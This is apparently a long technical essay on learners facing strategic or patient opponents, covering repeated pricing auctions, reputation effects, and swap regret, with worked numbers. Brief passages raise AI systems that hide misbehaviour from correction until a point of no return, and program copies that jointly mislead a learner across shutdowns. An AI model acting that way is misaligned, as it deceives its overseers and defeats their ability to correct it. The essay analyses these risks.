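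Another objection is that finding a good rule of thumb takes skill even in a chaotic system. The benefit of extra skill, rather than the amount needed to do as well as possible, may peak in the middle range. The test scores are also weak evidence, since firms choose executives for many qualities, and selecting for qualities other than intelligence lowers the average score even if intelligence helps at every level.

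Two of the replies are more damaging for a learner that ignores late consequences. One is that a capable planner wouldn't attempt a long plan where it has no advantage, but would look for a short plan that leads to a point of no return. The other is that when people discover bad behaviour late and train the system not to repeat it, the system may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid anything they would eventually notice. If 5% of candidate systems have long-term goals and the rest misbehave for quick gains, repeated correction leaves only the 5%. Defenders doubted that the misbehaviour could stay hidden for so long, because some of its effects would become known and alarm the people who rely on these systems.

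The forecasting argument also doesn't rule out delayed harm. It shows at most that a clever plan does no better than a simple rule at long range. But an opponent can follow a simple rule such as "Take 3 from the learner 2,000 rounds after each acceptance" without forecasting anything.

### When noise protects the learner

Uncertainty justifies a short horizon only if it makes the harm less likely to follow from the action. Suppose that in each round there is a 5% chance that an unrelated event, such as going out of business, permanently prevents the opponent from collecting. A penalty of 3 due after d rounds then reduces the learner's payoff by 3 × 0.95ᵈ on average. After 20 rounds this is 1.08, slightly more than the immediate gain of 1. From 22 rounds onwards it is less than 1, so accepting is the right choice and the learner can safely ignore penalties of this size.

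But the 21-round horizon depends on the size of the penalty and the opponent's risk of losing its claim each round, and the opponent may control both. If it can raise the penalty above 13, accepting is a mistake even at a delay of 50 rounds. If it can reduce the risk to 0.1% a round with a contract that binds its successors, the learner has to look almost 1,100 rounds ahead. A designer who relies on noise therefore needs a limit on the size of the harm as well as an estimate of the noise.

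The opponent may also be able to correct its plan along the way. Imagine that it wants to bring some quantity, such as the learner's cash reserve, to a particular level on a particular date. Random events shift the quantity each round by an amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the plan succeeds if the final error is below 2. An opponent that sets everything in motion at the start and then loses contact faces errors that build up with the square root of the delay. One that sees the current level and can offset the whole error each round has only the last round's noise to contend with. With normally distributed noise, the chances of success are:

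| Delay in rounds | No corrections | Last correction 25 rounds before the end | Correction every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 31% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 31% | 95% |

A longer delay makes the task much harder for an opponent that can't make corrections. If the opponent can make them, the delay hardly matters, and the opponent's success rate depends on how recently it could look and act. Real opponents can rarely cancel an error completely, so 95% is an upper limit in this example. Still, the weather comparison fails because a forecaster can't push the weather back on course. Keeping the learner's current state private, or limiting what the opponent can do in the meantime, protects the learner more than a long delay does.

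### When the opponent picks the harm

Relying on recovery has a similar weakness. Suppose a learner could later reverse 999 of the 1,000 proposals it might receive. If proposals arrive at random, a learner that accepts 100 of them has about a 90% chance of avoiding an irreversible one. But an opponent that writes the proposals can put the irreversible one first. The high share of reversible proposals is then a poor guide to the risk, because the opponent will look for the exceptions.

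Leaked data are one example. A company can change a leaked password within minutes, so its recovery cost is small and fixed. But it can't make leaked medical records secret again, and anyone who copied them can choose when to use them, so a single leak can cause harm after any delay. Someone who wants to cause a leak can also wait for a good opportunity, unlike the opponent in the impossibility theorem, who punishes the learner's first action forever.

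Whether a harm is reversible can depend on how long the learner runs. Suppose that signing a contract gives the learner a reward of 1 at once but reduces its reward by 3 in each of the next 3,650 rounds, about ten years if a round is a day. If the learner can hold only one such contract at a time, the most it still has to lose at any point is 10,950. The environment is therefore value-stable, and the contract does not change the learner's average reward over infinitely many rounds. But a learner that runs for 5,000 rounds and signs at the start loses more than 2 a round on average. For such a learner, a harm is reversible only if the reward lost in repairing it is small compared with what the learner can earn in its remaining time.

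Irreversible steps also weaken the protection that noise gives the learner. An opponent that gets a signature or a copy of the data in the next few rounds needs to predict only those rounds. It can decide how to use the signature or data later, once it sees how events turn out.

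## The view that the assumption holds when the learner is the more patient side

An opponent that postpones a harm usually postpones its own reward too, and it may not want to wait. Suppose that in the accept/refuse game the opponent pays the learner 1 for each acceptance and collects the penalty of 3 itself 20 rounds later. If the opponent discounts at γ = 0.9, the 3 is worth only 0.36 to it when it pays the 1, so it does better not to offer the deal. It profits only if the delay is at most 10 rounds at γ = 0.9, or 109 rounds at γ = 0.99. A learner that knew its opponent's γ could ignore longer delays, provided the opponent couldn't raise the penalty. If the opponent could take 30 instead of 3, it would profit at delays of up to 32 rounds even at γ = 0.9.

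### A buyer who refuses good prices

Economists and computer scientists have studied this kind of impatience most closely in repeated pricing. Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, and many of these attract only one bidder. The seller's revenue then depends on its reserve price, which the bidder either pays or refuses.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, model this as a game of T rounds. In round t the seller, who is the learner, posts a price pₜ between 0 and 1. The buyer values the item at vₜ, drawn from a fixed distribution that only the buyer knows. If the buyer accepts, the seller earns pₜ and the buyer gains γₜ(vₜ − pₜ), where the weights γₜ lie between 0 and 1 and never increase. In the standard case γₜ = γᵗ⁻¹. The seller doesn't discount, and it announces its pricing algorithm in advance, so the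 buyer can plan against it.

Suppose a buyer values every item at 0.8. If the buyer honestly accepted any price up to 0.8, a seller with low external regret would learn to charge close to that. But if the buyer refuses every price above 0.05, the seller learns that higher prices sell nothing and lowers its price to about 0.05. Its external regret is still low, because 0.05 was the best fixed price given those refusals. Amin and colleagues add that the lower a seller's external regret, the faster the buyer's refusals bring its price down.

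Policy regret is just as low, because the buyer ignores past prices and so counts as an oblivious opponent. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, minus what the seller earns from a buyer who plans.

The seller makes a version of the short-range assumption when it mistakenly treats each refusal as a response to the current price. The buyer is giving up a good purchase now to get lower prices later, and how many purchases it will give up depends on its patience.

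### How impatience limits the refusals

The simplest algorithm Amin and colleagues analyse is for a buyer whose value v never changes. The seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a number β just below 1 after each refusal, and keeps it the same after each acceptance. They prove that the buyer's best plan is to refuse for a while and then accept in every remaining round.

Refusing price p once more costs the buyer v − p now and saves it (1−β)p on every later purchase. Let T_γ be the sum of the buyer's discount weights over all T rounds. The later savings are worth at most (1−β)p · T_γ, and Amin and colleagues show that the buyer must therefore start accepting by the time the price falls below v / (1 + (1−β)T_γ).

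They recommend β = √T / (1+√T), which doesn't require the seller to know γ. Over 10,000 rounds this means cutting the price by about 1% after each refusal. For a buyer with v = 0.8, the best plans work out as follows:

| Buyer | T_γ | Refusals before first purchase | Price from then on | Seller's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 23 | 0.80 | 7,940 |
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 32 | 0.73 | 7,250 |
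| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 92 | 0.40 | 3,970 |
| No discounting | 10,000 | 481 | 0.008 | 79 |

The seller can get at most 8,000. It comes close to this against a buyer with γ = 0.9 but gets almost nothing from one that doesn't discount.

In general, the algorithm's strategic regret is at most about 4v · T_γ · √T, so regret per round shrinks to zero if T_γ grows more slowly than √T. At γ = 0.99 and T = 10,000, both T_γ and √T are 100, and the seller loses half its revenue. Over 100 million rounds, the same buyer would end up paying about 0.79.

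When the buyer's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues divide the game into phases that double in length. In the first part of each phase, the seller tries every price on its list a set number of times. In the second part, it charges whichever price earned most in those trials. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part, because its answers there don't affect future prices. Lying in the trials does affect prices, but the more trials there are, the more good purchases the buyer must refuse before it benefits. More trials also give the seller better estimates.

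### The lower bound

No seller can avoid the problem altogether. Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm there is a buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least T_γ/12. With a constant γ below 1, T_γ can never exceed 1/(1−γ), so the bound stops growing. Without discounting, T_γ equals T and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the game:

| Rounds | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | No discounting |
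|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 527 | 833 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.3 | 833 | 83,333 |

The proof reduces the series of sales to a single sale, in which the buyer gets the outcome of one round chosen at random, with probability proportional to that round's discount weight. The buyer's plan was already the best for its true value, so it can't gain in the single sale by imitating a buyer with a different value. But any single sale in which nobody gains by pretending leaves the seller short of the full value for some buyer, by at least a fixed amount. At a price of 0.5, for example, a buyer who values the item at 1 keeps half of that value. Converting back to the full series multiplies the shortfall by T_γ.

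Amin and colleagues find it surprising that the seller's difficulty isn't a lack of information. A seller that chose its prices at random would get honest answers, because the answers wouldn't affect later prices, and would soon have a good estimate of the buyer's values. But once it used that estimate to set prices, a patient buyer would have reason to answer dishonestly.

The lower bound concerns the worst buyer for each algorithm. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) instead averages over Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. It finds that in most of these games, a leader who doesn't know the game can learn effectively against a fully informed follower. This is more encouraging for a designer whose opponents arise more or less by chance than for one whose opponents choose which games to play against the learner.

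### Relative patience

The learner has to be more patient than its opponent, however patient it is in absolute terms. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, consider a seller that knows the distribution of the buyer's fixed value and wants to maximize expected revenue. If both sides discount equally, the seller can do no better than post one well-chosen price forever, so learning from the buyer's answers doesn't increase its revenue. If the buyer is less patient than the seller, prices that respond to those answers can earn more than any constant price, though in general the seller has to find them numerically.

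A seller that is less patient than its buyer can also beat the constant price, by making what Vanunts and Drutsa call a "big deal". It demands one large payment in the first round for all future items, and if the buyer refuses, it sells nothing. Suppose buyers' values v for each item are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the game never ends, the seller's γ is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.99. The best constant price is 0.5, which gives the seller an expected discounted revenue of 2.5. A buyer values the whole stream of items at 100v, so the best single payment to demand is 50. Half of all buyers will pay it, so the seller's expected revenue is 25.

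This suggests that a learner that can't wait could also settle everything at the start. But this works in the model because the seller's commitment is credible. A buyer who pays 50 in the first round has to trust the seller to deliver in every later round.

### Waiting before reacting

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for using the opponent's impatience to protect the learner from misleading responses. The learner ignores each response for D rounds, so its move in round t depends only on what happened up to round t − D. An opponent that gives a misleading response now can't benefit from it until D rounds later.

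If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the opponent could gain from that point on is worth at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ / (1−γ)

to it today. It will therefore never give up more than this in the current round to mislead the learner. To keep the amount below some small ε, the learner needs γᴰ/(1−γ) ≤ ε, or

D ≥ log( 1 / (ε(1−γ)) ) / log(1/γ).

For ε = 0.01, the wait is 66 rounds at γ = 0.9, 917 at γ = 0.99 and 11,508 at γ = 0.999. It grows somewhat faster than the opponent's effective horizon of 1/(1−γ). Greater precision lengthens the wait much less, since reducing ε to 0.0001 at γ = 0.9 raises it only from 66 rounds to 110.

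After such a wait, the learner can treat the opponent as one that cares only about the present round and makes small errors. The buyer with v = 0.8, for example, buys at a price of 0.7, because refusing would cost it 0.1, more than it could ever recover. At 0.795, refusing costs only 0.005, so it might refuse to mislead the seller. Each answer it gives is still one that a buyer who cared only about the present round would give if its value were somewhere between 0.79 and 0.81.

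Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a learner that waits this long has no more regret against the discounting opponent than against a worst-case short-sighted opponent with errors of that size. The learner then has to learn from slightly corrupted responses, which many existing algorithms can do as they are or with small changes.

In pricing, the seller keeps an interval that must contain v and tests its midpoint. After each answer it discards a quarter of the interval, rather than the half that ordinary binary search would discard, to leave a margin for error. Over a million rounds, it needs 49 tests to locate v to within a millionth. After each test it waits, charging the highest price it knows to be safe. At γ = 0.99 the waits add up to about 63,000 rounds, but the loss in each round shrinks as the interval narrows.

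Small errors can do more damage in other games. Suppose the learner is a defender who divides guards among several buildings and the opponent is an attacker who picks one. An attacker who is almost indifferent between two buildings may choose either, and the defender may lose far more at one than at the other. Once Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm finds a nearly optimal allocation, it slightly reduces protection at the building where an attack would harm the defender least, which gives the attacker a clear reason to choose that building.

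### What a slow reaction costs

A learner can slow down any learning algorithm by running D copies of it in turn. Each copy acts once every D rounds, so it receives the response to its last move before it acts again, but it learns from only a fraction 1/D of the rounds. If one copy would have regret √T over T rounds, D copies together have regret √(DT). With a million rounds and D = 917, this is about 30,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

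Haghtalab and colleagues do much better by choosing algorithms that suit a delay. For a buyer whose values vary, the seller can rotate through the remaining prices and drop each one once the old data show that it's inferior. The regret is then of order √T + T_γ, up to logarithmic factors, or about 1,100 in the same example. They also prove that updating only between batches of actions is equivalent to waiting, apart from a factor of two in the regret. Mini-batching slows the learner in the same way, but its purpose is to fill the opponent's memory with a single action.

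The proof behind this defence requires each round's payoffs to depend only on that round's moves. It therefore covers an opponent that manipulates the learner's beliefs, but not one that stores up harm to release later. In the accept/refuse game, a learner that waited 917 rounds before reacting to anything would accept 917 more times and lose another 1,834. Only the opponent's reluctance to wait for its reward protects the learner from such delayed harm.

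The calculation of D also requires discount weights that shrink by a constant factor each round. Suppose instead that the opponent discounts hyperbolically, giving a payoff k rounds ahead a weight of 1/(1+k). In a game of a million rounds, everything from round 917 onwards is still worth about 7 to the opponent, and the learner would have to wait about 990,000 rounds to reduce this to 0.01. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) still requires weights that shrink by a constant factor for its upper bound on the seller's regret, although it proves its lower bound for any positive weights that never increase.

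### Reputation as the same asymmetry

A patient player can also gain by influencing what short-sighted opponents expect. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees everything that happened before. The opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player always taking the action it would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg prove that the long-lived player's average payoff in any equilibrium then has a lower bound that approaches its Stackelberg value (here for commitment to a single action) as the player's γ approaches 1.

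Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, illustrates this with an established shop that faces one possible competitor after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter, and the shop decides whether to fight those that do. Suppose a competitor that enters gains 9 if the shop leaves it alone and loses 1 if the shop fights. A competitor will stay out if it thinks a fight is at least 90% likely.

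The shop decides to fight every competitor that enters, and the competitors initially think there is a 1% chance that it is the kind of shop that always fights. Each time a competitor enters because it thought a fight was less than 90% likely, and the shop fights, Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by more than 1/0.9. The probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 43 times (log(0.01)/log(0.9) ≈ 43.7). After that, every competitor stays out.

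The shop profits from this only if it's patient. The first 43 rounds account for 99% of the total discounted weight for a shop with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, 35% at γ = 0.99 and 4% at γ = 0.999. As in pricing, the side that can accept early losses influences how the other side behaves later.

Under this result, a learner that outlasts its opponents can keep to a policy, such as never accepting a certain kind of offer, until they expect it. But a learner that judges each round separately is in the competitors' position, and a patient opponent can shape its expectations as the optimizer did in the two-phase plan.

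A short memory doesn't necessarily protect a learner from a more patient player. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) shows that in some games, a sufficiently patient player can secure its commitment payoff however short its opponents' memories are. Wolitzky also describes a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which short-lived opponents decide how much to trust a patient player but can see only its last few moves. The patient player exploits them whenever its visible record is clean, then waits for trust to build up again.

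The result fails when the other side is also patient. Wolitzky explains that a long-lived opponent may suspect the player of following a rule such as "behave well until the opponent starts to cooperate, then punish it". Good behaviour cannot disprove this suspicion, because the opponent has never cooperated and so has never seen how the player would respond to cooperation.

Even shared interests may not be enough if the two sides are equally patient. In one game that Wolitzky discusses, both players get 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, and each thinks there is a small chance that the other always chooses B. Cripps and Thomas proved in 1997 that if this chance is small enough and both players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both get almost nothing. Convincing the other player takes too long when that player is patient enough to hold out.

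Opponents who can leave are another complication. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds a rule that decides after each period whether the game continues or ends for good, and argues that earlier work had ignored how this affects the incentive to build a reputation. A player that makes sacrifices in the early rounds to build a reputation gets nothing back if the game ends before the benefits arrive.

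### Which opponents are impatient

Amin and colleagues justify their assumption with examples from advertising. Advertisers want to reach people who have just looked at their products, and an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the film comes out. But the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) points out that most companies buy advertisements through a few large intermediaries, which meet the same seller billions of times a day and can plan for the long term. According to the survey, this almost reverses the asymmetry between a patient seller and short-sighted buyers, so the assumption is doubtful even in the market that inspired the model.

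The main reason is that γ applies to each round, not to each year. If a firm requires 10% annual interest to wait for payment and meets the learner once a day, its γ is about 0.9997 and its effective horizon is about 3,830 rounds. With ε = 0.01, the learner would have to wait roughly 49,000 rounds, or 135 years, before reacting. At a billion rounds a day, the firm's effective horizon is almost four trillion rounds. Any opponent that meets the learner often therefore has a long effective horizon in rounds, even if it's impatient by ordinary standards.

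A state that pursues the same policy for decades would be harder still to wait out. Software may be the hardest to wait out, because a program that has nothing else to do loses little by waiting. Its impatience would have to come mainly from the risk that someone will replace it or shut it down. A 1% risk per round gives γ = 0.99, as long as the program's objective gives no weight to what happens afterward.

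*EconEvals* (2025) tries to measure the patience of language models directly. It asks a model to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, then finds the annual interest rate that best fits the model's answers. Since the model is choosing for someone else, the rate describes its advice and may be a poor guide to how long it would wait for something it was pursuing itself.

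Such a rate may not exist. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that most of the models it tests, including several that reason before answering, don't respond to delay and reward as standard discounting requires. Some of these models were small, so larger ones may be more consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) suggests that the functions economists fit to human choices may not suit AI systems, and that researchers need to check whether the fitted preferences are stable across contexts. If γ changes with the wording of a question, a learner can't use it to calculate how long to wait.

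The opponent may also hide its patience. Suppose the learner tests it by offering either 1 now or 2 after 20 rounds. An opponent with γ = 0.9 takes the 1. One that doesn't discount prefers the 2, but it can take the 1 to appear impatient, giving up 1 per test. Ten tests would therefore reveal its patience only if it expected to gain less than 10 from appearing impatient.

A learner loses this protection entirely if it mistakes a patient opponent for an impatient one. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 waits 66 rounds and expects the opponent to sacrifice at most 0.01 in any round to mislead the learner. If γ is really 0.99, the future payoffs that the opponent can still influence are worth up to 51.5 to it, while a single round is worth at most 1. The opponent may then be willing to sacrifice a whole round's payoff many times.

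Haghtalab and colleagues give a method for some games, including pricing, that doesn't require the learner to know γ. It runs about log₂T copies of the algorithm in parallel, or 20 for a million rounds, with waits of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Each copy keeps a set of answers consistent with its own data. The opponent may mislead the copies with short waits, so when the sets conflict, the learner relies on the slower copies. The method increases regret by only a logarithmic factor. It doesn't help against an opponent whose effective horizon is close to the length of the game, because no copy waits long enough, and the lower bound rules out any other remedy.

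A limit on the opponent's ability to manipulate the learner could replace the requirement that the opponent be impatient. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a follower that knows how the leader learns and has a limited budget for distorting what the leader observes. The lower bounds on the leader's regret depend on that budget. In one example, the manipulation helps the leader because it partly corrects a bias in the leader's estimates.

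A designer may also be able to make opponents impatient. If a platform replaced the opponent with probability 10% each round, an otherwise patient opponent's γ would fall to 0.9, and the learner would need to wait only 66 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues note that their proof works for a succession of opponents as long as each one discounts. But replacement makes an opponent impatient only if it doesn't care about its successors. If the replacements are copies of the same program working towards the same goal, each copy can mislead the learner for the benefit of the next, and together they are as patient as a single opponent that never leaves.

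## The view that the learner should cap its losses and leave the assumption unproved

A designer who can't show that an opponent is forgetful or impatient can instead choose a learning rule that leaves the opponent little to gain from planning, so the learner doesn't need to assume anything about how far ahead the opponent looks. In repeated games where each round's payoffs depend only on that round's moves, rules that keep swap regret low do this. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent facing such a learner can't earn noticeably more per round than its Stackelberg value V, the most it could earn by openly committing to one strategy.

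### Counting missed gains action by action

External regret compares the learner with a single action played throughout. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action the learner used. Let xₜ be the learner's action in round t, and let uₜ(x) be the payoff that action x would have given it against the optimizer's actual move. A swap rule π names a replacement for every action, which may be the action itself. Over T rounds, swap regret is

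max over π of Σₜ ( uₜ(π(xₜ)) − uₜ(xₜ) ).

With three actions, there are 27 swap rules. Three of them replace every action with the same one. External regret covers only those three, so it can never exceed swap regret.

The two-phase strategy shows how much the two measures can differ. The table covers the learner that always chose the action with the highest past total. It groups the rounds by the action the learner played and gives the total that each action would have earned in each group.

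| Learner played | Rounds | Optimizer's moves | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5,500 | 5,000 Top, 500 Bottom | 0 | −4,500 | 0 |
| Right | 4,500 | 4,500 Bottom | −4,500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| All rounds | 10,000 | 5,000 of each | −4,500 | 0 | 0 |

The learner earned 0 in every row. The bottom row therefore gives an external regret of 0, while the row for Right gives a swap regret of 4,500.

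Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, presents it as a form of delegation:

1. The learner runs a separate copy of the ordinary algorithm for each action. Every copy recommends a probability for each of the actions.
2. The learner looks for probabilities that reproduce themselves. If it picks a copy with these probabilities and follows that copy's advice, it must end up playing each action with the same probability as before.
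3. After the round, the learner gives each copy the payoffs of all the actions, multiplied by the probability of the action that the copy belongs to.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. A's copy recommends A with probability 0.9, and B's copy recommends A with probability 0.3. The learner plays A with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. This means the learner plays A as often as it follows A's copy. Since that copy has low external regret, replacing A with another action would not have done much better, and the same is true of B.

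For k actions whose payoffs span a range h, the method keeps swap regret below 2h√(kT log k), while multiplicative weights keeps external regret below 2h√(T log k). In the game with Top and Bottom, these limits are about 726 and 419 over 10,000 rounds, so the stronger guarantee allows little extra regret when there are few actions. This version requires the learner to see the payoff each action would have given, but Hartline notes that the method also extends to learners that see only their own payoff.

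### Why the optimizer can't earn more than V

The proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action, as the table does. For each action b, let β_b be the share of rounds in which the learner played b, and let ρ_b be the average amount it could have gained in each of those rounds by switching to the best replacement. The swap regret per round, r, is the sum of β_b · ρ_b over all actions.

Now take the optimizer's average mix of moves during the rounds in which the learner played b. If ρ_b is zero, b is a best response to that mix. The optimizer could have committed to the same mix openly and received the same response, so by the definition of V it earned at most V per round in this group. If ρ_b is small but positive, b is nearly a best response, and the optimizer may earn slightly more. Hartline shows that the excess is at most C · ρ_b, where C is a constant that depends on the game but not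 on its length. The optimizer's average over all the groups is therefore at most

Σ over b of β_b · (V + C · ρ_b) = V + C · r.

As r shrinks towards zero, the limit approaches V.

The proof doesn't depend on the order of the rounds or the reasons for the optimizer's moves. The same limit on the learner's losses therefore applies whether the optimizer plans a million rounds ahead, responds to everything the learner has done, or follows a fixed schedule. This is the approach's main attraction for a designer who doesn't know what kind of opponent to expect.

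In the game with Top and Bottom, V is 0 and C is 2. Right stays within ρ of a best response only if the optimizer plays Bottom with probability at most (1 + ρ)/2, so the optimizer can earn at most 2ρ a round. The two-phase strategy reaches this limit, earning 9,000 against a learner whose swap regret was 4,500. Against a learner whose swap regret is at most 726, no strategy can earn more than about 1,450 in 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the limit falls to about 0.015 a round, while the two-phase strategy earns 0.9 a round from a learner that follows its totals.

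The strategy fails just after the learner moves from Left to Right. A learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each action it plays. Mid's deficit from the first half of the game is in the record for Left, and the record for Right is almost empty. After one round of Right against Bottom, the record for Right has −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so Mid already looks best.

If each copy followed its highest total, the learner would settle on Mid almost at once and the optimizer would lose 2 a round for the remaining 4,500 rounds, turning its profit of 9,000 into a loss of about the same size. Algorithms that actually guarantee low swap regret shift more gradually, but they also reach Mid long before the end.

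No weaker condition gives the same protection in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than it would at V per round. In that game, the optimizer's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from the best swap. A learner that responds optimally to a fixed strategy has nothing to gain from a swap, so V is at most 0. But the optimizer can reproduce the sequence that caused the regret and earn R/2 in total. For the two-phase sequence, that is 2,250.

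### How long the cap takes to work

The constant C can be very large, and then the cap is useful only if the learner's swap regret is tiny. Hartline gives the following game, with the optimizer's payoff listed first. The learner's small payoff is 0.01 here, but it can be any positive number.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to play Left against Up. If the optimizer commits to playing Up with any positive probability, the learner's best response is Right, so V is 0. But a learner that plays Left loses only 0.01 a round, and a learning algorithm takes a long time to respond to such a small difference. Here C is 1/0.01, or 100.

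Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with a standard learning rate for 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1. With only two actions, its low external regret also ensures low swap regret. If the optimizer plays Up in every round, the learner's probability of playing Left falls from 50% to about 30% by the end. The optimizer earns about 4,000 in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0, while the learner forgoes only 40. Over a million rounds, with the learning rate set for that length, the optimizer's average falls from 0.4 to about 0.08 a round. If the learner's payoff for Right were 0.001, the average would take 100 million rounds to fall to 0.08.

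The optimizer repeats one move here, so it doesn't need to plan. The learner loses almost nothing, so a designer who cares only about the learner's payoff can ignore the problem. The problem becomes serious if the optimizer gains by harming someone whose interests the learner's payoffs leave out.

### Opponents that don't know the learner's payoffs

So far the optimizer has known what the learner wants. The cap is harder to achieve when that information is private, even though privacy might seem to protect the learner.

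Suppose the learner is a buyer who values an item at 0.4 in 60% of rounds and at 0.8 in the rest. The value is random and independent across rounds, and only the buyer sees it. A seller that commits to one price does best at 0.4, which the buyer accepts at either value, so V is 0.4. A seller that could see the value each round would charge that amount and earn an average of 0.56 per round.

Mansour and colleagues prove that running a separate algorithm with low swap regret for each value guarantees only the weaker cap, 0.56 in this example. They also show that in some games an optimizer can beat V by an amount that grows in proportion to T. They fix this by treating each complete plan, such as "buy if the value is 0.8, refuse if it is 0.4", as a single action and keeping swap regret low over plans. That restores the cap at V, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of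 types of private information. With three actions and ten types, there are 59,049 plans. Ignoring constants, the bound on regret over a million rounds is then about 0.8 a round, which is too high to protect the learner.

Later work has removed much of this drawback. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues identified a condition in 2025, profile swap regret, that is necessary and sufficient for the cap in such games, and found efficient algorithms that satisfy it.

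A buyer whose value never changes is worse off, because the seller has to discover that value only once. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) proves that a seller who adapts can extract almost all the surplus from any buyer with low external regret. This includes every buyer with low swap regret, since low swap regret implies low external regret.

Suppose the buyer's permanent value is either 0.4 or 0.8. The seller first charges 0.6 for a while. A buyer with low regret must soon buy in most rounds if its value is 0.8, and refuse in most if its value is 0.4. For the rest of the game, the seller charges 0.79 if the buyer mostly bought and 0.39 if it mostly refused. If the seller initially thinks there is a 60% chance of the lower value, its average revenue approaches 0.55, compared with 0.4 at the best single price. A buyer with the higher value gains 0.01 a round at 0.79,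 compared with 0.4 a round at the best single price.

This is consistent with the theorem of Deng and colleagues. Against a buyer known to value the item at 0.8, the seller's Stackelberg value is 0.8, and the seller earns less than that. But the theorem caps the seller's earnings at what a seller who already knew the buyer's value could earn, and the buyer reveals that value by learning efficiently.

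Okumura proposes an algorithm that avoids this. The buyer first tries every action equally often, on a schedule that doesn't depend on how much it values the item, and records how often each action gets the item and at what price. In a game of a million rounds, it tries each action 1,000 times. It then learns in the usual way, but keeps checking the results against these records. If the terms for any action change by more than chance can explain, the buyer refuses to trade for the rest of the game. A seller who knows this does better to keep its terms fixed. In the long run, each type of buyer then gets at least what it would get under the seller's best fixed terms.

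The threat deters only a seller who knows the buyer will carry it out. It also depends on refusal giving the buyer exactly 0 from then on, whatever the seller does. In the accept/refuse game, penalties for past acceptances would keep arriving after the learner stopped accepting. If the delay were longer than the testing period, the learner would finish testing before seeing any penalty.

### Two learners that an optimizer can manipulate together

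Low swap regret protects one learner against one optimizer, but it doesn't protect a group of learners that choose independently. Collina and colleagues show this with a game in which an optimizer and two learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer. The optimizer earns 1 if the learners choose differently.

Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with multiplicative weights and a learning rate of 1/√T. They see the same moves by the optimizer and update in the same way, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1. But each draws its own action independently. The chance that they differ is

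2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²,

which is highest when p is exactly one half. The optimizer therefore wants to keep the learners from learning to favour either action.

It can do this by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The counts of the two moves never differ by more than one, so over 10,000 rounds p stays within 0.0025 of one half. The learners differ in almost exactly 50% of rounds.

No fixed random mix works as well. If the optimizer favours one move, both learners come to favour it too, and they differ less often. Even with a fair coin, one side typically leads by about 100 after 10,000 tosses, which is enough to make both learners choose that side about 62% of the time. They then differ in only 47% of rounds, and in a little over 48% on average over the whole game.

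The advantage of alternating is thus about 1.5 percentage points. It doesn't disappear in longer games, because the typical lead grows as √T while the learning rate shrinks as 1/√T. Each learner's swap regret per round still goes to zero. Collina and colleagues prove a much smaller gap, about 0.00001 a round in long games, but under their definition any lasting gap makes the learners jointly manipulable. An optimizer that varies its play over time does better than one that plays any fixed mix.

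The example is mild in other respects. Each learner matches the optimizer about half the time whether the optimizer alternates or tosses a coin, so the manipulation doesn't lower the learners' payoffs. The optimizer also earns well below the Stackelberg value. Against a fair coin, both learners are indifferent between their actions, and if one always played 0 and the other always played 1, the optimizer would earn 1 a round.

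The proof for a single learner fails here because each learner's swap regret concerns only its own action. Sorting the rounds by both learners' actions gives four groups. Low swap regret ensures that 0 is nearly a best response on average over all the rounds in which the first learner plays 0. Those rounds make up two of the groups, one for each action of the second learner, and 0 may be a poor choice within either group alone.

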